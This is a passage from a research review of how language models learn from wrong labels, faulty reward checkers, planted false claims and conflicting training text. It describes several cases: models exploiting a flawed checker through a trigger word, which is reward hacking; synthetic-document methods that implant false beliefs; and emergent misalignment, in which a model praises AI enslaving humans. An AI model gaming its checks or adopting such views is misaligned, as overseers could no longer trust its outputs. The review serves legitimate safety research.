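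The difference seems to arise during learning, and the model probably doesn't recall a definition's source when it answers a question. In the standard setup, a linear probe on the model's activations couldn't be used to identify which tag a string's definition had carried. Even before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, a training step on one with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers to related questions than a step on one with the unreliable tag did. The effect weakened when each training step used many examples at once, but so did performance on everything else, so the cause remains uncertain.

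Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe a related test in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) put a fixed string in front of useful documents. Models trained this way answered questions about those documents better. "Useful" depended on how many documents covered the subject, not on whether they were accurate. Both tests used artificial data with tags that were easy to spot, while a model that learns from the web would have to infer reliability from web addresses, style or authors' names.

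### Structured sequences before noisy text

Training a model on artificial sequences before it sees any text can also make it more tolerant of bad text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers briefly on such sequences, then on web text in which they had replaced some passages with random tokens (words and word fragments). They measured recovery by the average surprisal of the next token in clean text that the models hadn't seen.

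The artificial sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. Each network keeps a fixed-size memory, which it updates after every token and uses to choose the next one. The sequences look like noise but depend on a hidden state, which a model has to infer to predict them well. At one billion parameters and with 15 per cent of passages corrupted, a model trained first on 65 million of these tokens needed 49 per cent less text to match a model that had not trained on them. At 160 million parameters, the gains grew as more text was corrupted. Gains also appeared when Guo and colleagues scrambled the order of tokens, and on unaltered low-quality web pages.

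Everything after the first phase was identical, so the gain must come from the different starting weights. Starting with random tokens didn't help, and starting with extra clean text helped only marginally. Sequences with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as the recurrent networks' output gave at most about a quarter of the gain. The gain also largely disappeared when the recurrent networks were very large or few in number. The models evidently gained from learning long-range structure, but Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the models had learned to represent a hidden state.

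Guo and colleagues used attention, the weights by which each position in a transformer draws on earlier positions, to measure how much corrupted tokens drew on other corrupted tokens. At the start of training on text, this was higher in the models that had seen the artificial sequences than in ordinary models. Within the first 2,000 steps it fell below the level in ordinary models, where it rose as training went on. Ordinary models were learning to use noise to predict more noise. The difference between the two kinds of model was largest in the later layers.

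Random tokens are easy to distinguish from sentences, whereas a false sentence can have the same grammar and vocabulary as a true one. These results therefore concern garbled text, and a model that handles garbled text better than another might accept falsehoods just as readily as the other does.

### Recording who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building the distinction between claims and facts into the training data. They describe a system called Scientist AI, which they hope will make honest predictions without developing goals of its own. Before training, a program would convert all text into two kinds of records. A "communication act" records that a named source said something, with the place and date. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. Everything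 that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act.

Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would contain the statement that the society published this claim in 2025, which is true whatever the Earth's shape.

Training would not aim to predict the next word. If D is the set of all records and P₀ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, the system's probability Q for a statement y in a context x should approach the Bayesian posterior:

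Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D).

The system looks for hidden causes that would explain the records. When a record reports a claim, one of the candidate causes must be that the claim is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that even if many people called the Earth flat, the system wouldn't have to believe them, because a group with shared false beliefs would be a better explanation and would fit everything else we know about the planet. This follows from Bayes' rule, since a statement isn't evidence for its content if the group would make it whether or not it was true.

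The system's hypotheses therefore allow for errors in what people say but not in the factual observations, which the formal model assumes are all true. If the conversion program marked a falsehood as a fact, the system would have to reject every explanation inconsistent with it, just as a single wrong label eliminated error-free addition. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and they recommend checking the data and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. They expect some protection against planted falsehoods, which would count only as evidence that someone had made a claim, but not against attacks on the conversion program.

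Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy depends on several assumptions. At least one of the causal models has to be correct, whereas Jewson's review of misspecification treats it as normal in practice that none is. Bengio and colleagues reply that they allow any model that a computer program can express. The data must also be informative enough, and nobody can have selected them to steer the result. With enough training, the system's answers have to converge to the posterior on the questions that people will ask. The best explanations of the records must usually involve facts about the world, not only people's statements. A statement in factual form also has to mean what a reader would take it to mean.

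Critics may doubt the assumptions about explanations and meaning. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the system would rarely see a confirmed fact. If asked whether a claim about history is true, it might instead give the probability that people would say it is.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the system has to assign a probability to the truth of every claim it reads, so it gets practice with factual statements in every subject. They also expect the system to favor facts as explanations, because one fact can explain many texts. If a chemical compound has some property, that fact explains what many people wrote about it, while a system without the fact would need a separate reason for each text. They argue that a system that took "x is true" to mean "people say x" would fail to fit the measurements, contradictions and logical consequences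 elsewhere in the data.

This argument is reasonable where such evidence exists. But requiring a system to assign a probability to a statement doesn't determine how it interprets the statement. "Most people believe x" is also a single hypothesis that explains many texts. The data can distinguish it from "x is true" only if some record bears on x independently of opinion, or if people's errors show a pattern that the facts help to explain. Where a misconception is almost universal and nobody has recorded a relevant measurement, both interpretations could fit the data equally well. A few verified examples are enough to choose between two rules for adding numbers, because each rule covers every sum. They help much less in history or psychology, where one verified fact may have no bearing on the next claim.

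Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still have to validate their premises about facts as explanations. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden statements would drift. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents instead of what a person would say. Bengio doesn't claim to have solved it. He argues that the system might not report everything it represents internally, but that with enough data and computing power its confident answers would be trustworthy.

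No experiment had tested the proposal when LawZero published it in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion program must achieve but give no algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of the system.

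The closest evidence, the experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, shows that labels on training text can change how much a model learns from it, but the effect was small. In the main version of that experiment, the tags marked sources that were always right or always wrong, whereas the claim in a communication act can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the finished system both whether a claim is true and whether someone asserted it, and checking that the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also suggest testing it on kinds of statements that it saw mostly as people's claims during training, where it would be hardest to tell whether a system had learned the facts or only learned to predict opinion.

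## Pretrained models trained on faulty labels and faulty rewards

Language models usually learn to predict a vast amount of text in pretraining, then learn a particular task in fine-tuning from labelled examples or rewards. If some of those labels or rewards are wrong, a model that learned enough about the subject in pretraining might still give the right answer. Researchers test this by comparing models with more and less pretraining, or models from different developers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a world model, because pretraining also gives a model memorised facts, habits of style and practice with common question formats.

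### Learning from a weaker model

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and in the test a small model stands in for the people. The small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels. A copy of the student trains on correct labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The measure of recovery is the performance gap recovered:

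PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 70 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 82, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. A student that copied every label would score 70 and recover nothing, so this student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 12 questions in 100. A student that does worse than its supervisor recovers a negative percentage. The percentage can make a small gain look large. If the supervisor scores 88 per cent and the ceiling is 90, recovering 60 per cent of the gap means gaining 1.2 points.

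Burns and colleagues found that strong pretrained models consistently outperformed their weak supervisors. To do so, a student has to leave out some of the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes these are for a simple kind of student, one that minimises squared error using a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a student can express some patterns but not others. Let I be the part of the supervisor's squared error that follows patterns the student can express, O the remaining part, and A the error the student would have after unlimited training on correct labels. Then

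supervisor's error = I + O
student's error = A + I.

The student does better than its supervisor if O is greater than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, a student trained by a supervisor with an average squared error of 5 ends up with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can express the largest part of the supervisor's error. Richer features lower A, but they may also let the student express more of the supervisor's error, so they don't always help it learn from a bad supervisor.

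Li and Cai also construct two situations that share the same inputs and the same labels from two supervisors, but in which the student should trust the supervisors to opposite degrees. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the situations, but a limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on the supervisors and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

### How much pretraining a student needs

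Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how pretraining affects a student's chances of outperforming its supervisor. In their mathematical model, inputs are points in d-dimensional space, and the correct label depends only on how far a point lies along one direction, so the task reduces to finding that direction. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat wrong. Pretraining, which needs no labels, finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction.

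A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost at right angles to the correct one when the dimension d is large. If the labels follow no simple trend and the number of examples is proportional to d, this student makes almost no progress even with correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the correct direction can learn. If D is its distance from that direction, training pulls it closer with a strength of at least μD² − φD, where μ depends on the task and φ is an upper bound on the supervisor's bias. The student therefore keeps getting closer as long as D is greater than φ/μ. The proof guarantees this only up to a starting angle of about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, depending on the formula for the labels, but in simulations it held up to about 50 degrees.

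In one simulation, a student that started about 84 degrees off never outperformed its supervisor in 2,000 training steps. Students that started within about 46 degrees quickly did, but with further training their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. This is expected because the student and the supervisor have the same form, and the direction that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly is the supervisor's own, so the student loses its advantage as it finishes learning those labels.

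The language-model evidence comes from 471 checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The task was to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, and a supervisor model of about a billion parameters from the same family supplied the labels. Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Performance rose steadily with later checkpoints and then levelled off. Each student made only one pass through the data, so this experiment did not test whether the supervisor's errors return in language models after long training.

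Later checkpoints have had more pretraining than earlier ones, but Yao and colleagues didn't measure the checkpoints' world models. They found that the accuracy of linear probes on a checkpoint's activations predicted its success as a student better than its pretraining loss did. But the students were linear classifiers on frozen activations, so the probes were a very similar test. The correlation suggests that a student resists bad labels better when the relevant concept is easy to read from its activations.

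### Supervisors that rely on shortcuts

In the Waterbirds photographs, most birds appear against their usual background, and a supervisor may go by the background instead of the bird. Its errors then follow a rule. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, proved when a student can still improve on such a supervisor in a simplified regression task. Let a be the share of unusual backgrounds in the supervisor's training data, b their share in the examples it labels for the student, and t their share in the test. If these examples are plentiful and the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the student's gain is proportional to

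m + s[(t − a)² − (b − a)²],

where m is the number of background features the supervisor uses and s measures how sharply the two kinds of background differ.

If a and b are equal, the gain is always positive. But suppose unusual backgrounds make up 40 per cent of the supervisor's data, 10 per cent of the student's and half of the test. The term in square brackets is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the student does worse than its supervisor if s is more than 12.5 times m. The supervisor's errors are smallest on the mixture it trained on, so a student trained on a different mixture learns from worse labels.

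Liu and colleagues then tested pairs of pretrained image networks on four photograph datasets, training only the final layer of each network. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, students beat it on average if their own data were equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data can therefore reduce its gain if the supervisor that labels the data is biased.

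Their remedy is to train the student once, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those with a modified loss. If the student gives probability p to the supervisor's label, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual surprisal, −ln p. With q = 0.5, a label to which the student gives a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 1.8 instead of 4.6, so training pushes a confident student less strongly towards labels it considers unlikely. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds by 21 per cent relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training.

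Confident examples include fewer unusual backgrounds, so part of this gain comes from making the student's data resemble the supervisor's. The networks differed in design and pretraining, and Liu and colleagues ranked them by accuracy. Their theory assumes that the stronger network separates birds from backgrounds better, but they didn't measure this in their experiments.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

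Researchers can also corrupt correct labels themselves, which lets them control the kind of error. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong labels with those of typing and grammatical errors in the input. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, at judging whether reviews are positive.

| Model | Parameters | No errors | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | Typing errors in 40% of inputs |
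|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Wrong labels did by far the most damage, while errors in the input changed accuracy by less than half a point at every level. The comparison is uneven, because a wrong label reverses the answer, while a typing error changes one character in about a tenth of the words. Wrong labels also did the most harm in translation and in answering questions about a passage, though some results there were erratic. Llama-2's score for question answering fell from 85.7 to 79.0 and then to 52.2 as the share of wrong answers rose to 30 per cent, but recovered to 73.9 at 40 per cent. Most settings were run only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

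Larger models were not always more resistant to wrong labels. Qwen2 is four times as large as GPT-2 but lost more than twice as much accuracy when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. The models also differ in pretraining data and design, so the results can't show which of these differences matters. Activations in the early layers were almost the same whether or not the models were fine-tuned on wrong labels. The differences were mainly in the later layers, which carry most of the information about the task. Wrong labels may therefore leave much of what a model learned in pretraining intact. The study did not test whether any of it was a world model.

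All these wrong labels were random. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared random errors with consistent ones. Its model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters and sorts messages by choosing among named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Laya trained on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled. For random errors, Khan and Misri replaced the correct option with another option at random. For consistent errors, they always replaced it with the option that Laya was most likely to confuse with it after training on correct labels.

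Accuracy with correct labels was 86.9 per cent. Random errors in 10 per cent of labels had no detectable effect, but errors in 20 per cent lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and errors in 40 per cent lowered it by 8.7. Consistent errors in 20 per cent of labels lowered it by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. In both cases, the correct option remained the most common label for each kind of message, so a model that learned the exact proportions and always chose the most common label would have lost no accuracy.

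Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting once. They used the test messages to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the damage. They also did not test a wrong option that was fixed but not confusable, so either property could be responsible for it. Pretraining helped when labels were scarce. With 143 correctly labelled messages, Laya beat a simple word-counting classifier by 21 points, but with all 2,818 the lead was under one point. The benefit with few labels may not carry over to learning from wrong data.

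### Rewards from an imperfect checker

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own attempts. For mathematics and programming, the scores often come from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the program on a set of tests. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training changes the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

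advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers receive a reward, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such checkers. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, for example because it expects "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If f is the probability that a wrong answer passes and n the probability that a correct one fails, the strength of the signal is

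J = 1 − f − n,

the difference between a correct answer's chance of a reward and a wrong answer's. On MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, one checker based on fixed rules had no false positives and 10.4 per cent false negatives, so J was 0.90. A language model acting as checker had 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives, which lowers J to 0.50.

False negatives remove part of the signal and push the model away from correct answers whose form the checker rejects. One model began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. False positives reinforce wrong answers. In a programming experiment, models trained with a checker at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 when its errors were mostly false positives and 16.0 when they were mostly false negatives. Models trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8.

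Models tolerate a surprising number of random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With probability p, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Without reversals, the average reward on 90 other problems was 0.890. It fell by less than one percentage point for values of p up to 20 per cent, by about two points at 30 per cent, and sharply from 40 per cent. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

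Reversing the rewards of a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so with 30 per cent of groups reversed it keeps the right sign and 40 per cent of its size. Reversing single answers is worse. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, and every advantage stays at zero. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, and training strongly reinforces a mistake. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with p at 10 per cent, the final reward was 0.883 when they reversed whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed single answers, against 0.884 with no errors.

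Tolerance of faulty rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 per cent. The difference may reflect what the two models learned in pretraining, but neither result measures a world model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so conclusions about tolerance may not apply to other models.

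Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In one set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it earned too little reward. A model has to produce the trigger before training can reinforce it, so a weak model may never discover a flaw that a more capable one exploits.

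### Wrong answer keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied checkers that work properly but have the wrong answer in the key. If the model never gives that wrong answer, every attempt scores 0 and the question is wasted, but if it sometimes does, training reinforces that answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the correct answers with either text the model was unlikely to write or the model's own wrong answers. The table gives the average score in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

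| Wrong keys | Unlikely answers: ordinary training | Unlikely answers: with refinement | Model's own mistakes: ordinary training | Model's own mistakes: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When 90 per cent of the answer keys were unlikely wrong answers, the 80 or so correct keys still raised the model's score by 11 points. Training made the model worse when 90 per cent of the keys instead matched its own mistakes.

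With half the keys wrong, the model's most frequent answer at first became more accurate on questions with wrong keys and on those with correct keys alike. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem correctly also helps with similar ones. Their analysis gives a limit on the share of wrong keys below which this effect wins:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

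G_c is the average strength of the updates from questions with correct answer keys, G_n is the average strength of those from questions with wrong keys, and γ measures how much learning the correct answer to one question promotes the correct answer to another. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is one half, the limit is one third.

Their refinement method uses the early improvement to correct the keys. It replaces a key with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has become more common over successive rounds and is the most frequent over the whole history. Over 90 per cent of the replacements were correct in the experiment with half the keys wrong. The method relies on the model favouring the correct answer from the start, and the theorem assumes that this answer is initially more probable than the wrong key. The experiment is the clearest evidence that a model's earlier knowledge can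 override bad supervision, but Yang and colleagues didn't examine whether that knowledge was a general method, a set of partial methods or remembered solutions.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another option is to build a hypothesis about the checker into training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

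(r − f) / (1 − f − n).

With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. A correct answer then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0. Because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, the usual advantage calculation would cancel it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values directly.

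The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, n. It gives accepted answers a weight of n and rejected answers a weight of n − 1 (0.2 and −0.8 in the example). These weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely and on average leaves correct ones alone. Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

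With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points in four models. In an artificial test where correct answers had a 5 or 45 per cent chance of rejection, depending on their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.3 to 31.9, while uncorrected training lowered it to 17.6. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction fails when errors in the answer key match the model's own mistakes, even if it uses the true error rates. Nobody had tested either correction against errors that a model can trigger. Both corrections represent the checker, which is part of the data-generating process, and do not change the model's knowledge of mathematics.

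### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. In the best-known case, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

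Random rewards should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that these changes don't quite cancel because of clipping, which limits how much one training update can change an answer's probability. They say the remaining imbalance strengthens habits the model already has, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to help with mathematics. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found the imbalance too small to explain the gains, and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family.

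*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that test problems had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this account to Qwen3-8B, which also improved with incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo did not. But Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation in the completion test, and its improvement can't itself count as evidence of a leak, because that improvement is what the leak is supposed to explain.

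A model can also be good at a task without having seen the test. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found no sign of leaks in two sets of reasoning puzzles on which both a Qwen and a Llama model did well when given several attempts. It attributes the conflicting results to how well a model's existing abilities match the task. This could explain why random rewards help some models, since a model that often finds the right answer may need only a small change in style or format to answer correctly more reliably.

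The best-controlled experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), used two OLMo-2 checkpoints with the same architecture and number of parameters. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but one gained more on average, and its results varied more. Since the rewards and the algorithm were identical, something in the checkpoints' earlier training must have mattered. Prompts made of random tokens with no hint of a task produced little improvement, so the gain seems to require the model to recognise the task. The comparison doesn't show whether the checkpoint that gained more had learned more mathematics, a more useful style or some of the test problems.

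## Training data that contradicts what a language model already knows

The faulty labels and rewards described so far mostly taught models wrong answers to a single task. Researchers have also trained models on text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, then measured how many of their answers on other subjects got worse. An ideal learner would attribute one absurd claim to an unreliable source and keep its other beliefs. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the new text more probable, with no step at which the model accepts or rejects a claim.

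### One surprising text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far the effects of training on a single odd text spread through a model's knowledge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the 1,320 short texts in their dataset, Outlandish. Each contains one of 12 keywords that name colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from true facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to scrambled words. One describes hurricanes as a popular gathering place and ends by claiming that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion".

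The researchers added one text at a time to a model's ordinary training, where it took the place of one of the eight examples in each step for 20 to 40 steps. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand. After training on the hurricane text, a model offered vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this spread priming, and score it as the average over the test prompts of

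P(key word after training) / P(key word before training).

If the probability that the model gives "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the score for that prompt is 1,000. A model can therefore have a high score and still rarely give the odd answer.

Of eight measurements made before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the key word where it appeared in the text. Texts in which this probability was below about one in 1,000, a surprisal of ten bits, caused priming, and the others caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to cause priming. Prompts on a different theme, such as countries instead of colours, showed much less priming.

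The least believable texts thus did the most damage, whereas an ideal learner would be least affected by them. One possible reason is that a model has to change more to memorise a surprising word than an expected one. In PaLM-2, priming rose together with memorisation during the first few steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not, and Sun and colleagues say that they do not yet understand the mechanism. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put a text in the prompt instead of training on it.

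Two remedies reduced priming. The first rewrites a text to spread the surprise over several words. For example, the new version of a text claiming that a ripe banana is vermilion mentions a bright red-orange colour before the word "vermilion". On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The second remedy discards the largest 8 per cent of the weight updates. In PaLM-2 it cut priming by a median of 96 per cent, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Both remedies left the model's memory of the odd text largely intact, so they limited the claim's effect on other contexts but did not make the model reject it.

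### Thousands of documents that agree

Priming spreads a word to other contexts, but a model that calls sand vermilion may draw no other conclusions from the hurricane text. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to make a model treat a false claim as true in everything it does. Researchers describe a world in which the claim holds, have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 such documents per claim mixed with as many ordinary web pages. It compared the results with those of stating the claim in the prompt and of editing the weights directly.

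They measured what they call depth of belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. A model trained to treat 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F, might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the claim survived a challenge, such as a notice that the model's training had included a falsehood, or four rounds of argument with another model. In both tests, a language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Third, they used linear probes to test whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

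Direct weight editing did poorly throughout. Claims placed in the prompt did well on indirect tasks but failed when challenged. Claims from synthetic documents usually survived, though this depended on their plausibility. The last column below comes from a strict test on a smaller Llama model, which used probes to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Behaviour under challenge | Strict probe |
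|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | Missed every claim |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | Missed three claims in five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up | Usually detected |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Usually detected |

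The more likely the original model was to choose a false claim in a multiple-choice question, the better the claim took hold in training, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests. Knowledge from pretraining therefore gave partial protection, mainly against claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Telling Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, to think longer and more critically made almost no difference to how often it repeated the false claims.

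Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. They started with poor ones, full of vague statements, contradictions and blanks such as "[Name Here]", and had a language model revise one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the invented world, or having them state the claim more directly, helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions in their best documents with respected real ones, or removing all affiliations, had no clear effect. Using plain language instead of technical terms weakened the claim on some tests, but those revisions also made the documents more generic.

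This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models learn more from definitions with a reliable tag, but those tags had predicted which definitions would agree with other training data. In the synthetic documents, respected and unknown institutions all made the same claim, so nothing in training showed that one kind of source was more accurate. Agreement among thousands of documents is good evidence when their authors work independently, but these documents all came from one generator with one brief. A learner that recognised this would have counted them as little more than a single report.

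Paraphrases of a single description taught a model to repeat the claim when asked about it, but documents generated from many different prompts made it much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. This difference between repeating and applying a claim may help explain why Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims took hold least, while Sun and colleagues found that surprising texts spread most. Sun and colleagues counted stray appearances of a word after a few repetitions of one text, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model's answers followed from the claim, which requires connecting the claim with other things the model has learned.

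Training a model on documents about one false claim can make it worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* by asking models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral, were real, and comparing the probability of "real" for the two groups. They then trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a statement of the claim. Given a new claim in its prompt, this model followed it without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. It abandoned the claim more easily under pressure than models trained on one claim, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. A likely reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that the opening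 statement already accounted for each document's odd content, so training changed less of what the model treated as real.

### What kind of author writes insecure code

Training a language model on narrow data that conflict with its usual conduct can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

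Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the request explained why the user wanted it, for example to teach a class. Since the insecure code was identical, the cause had to be what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it.

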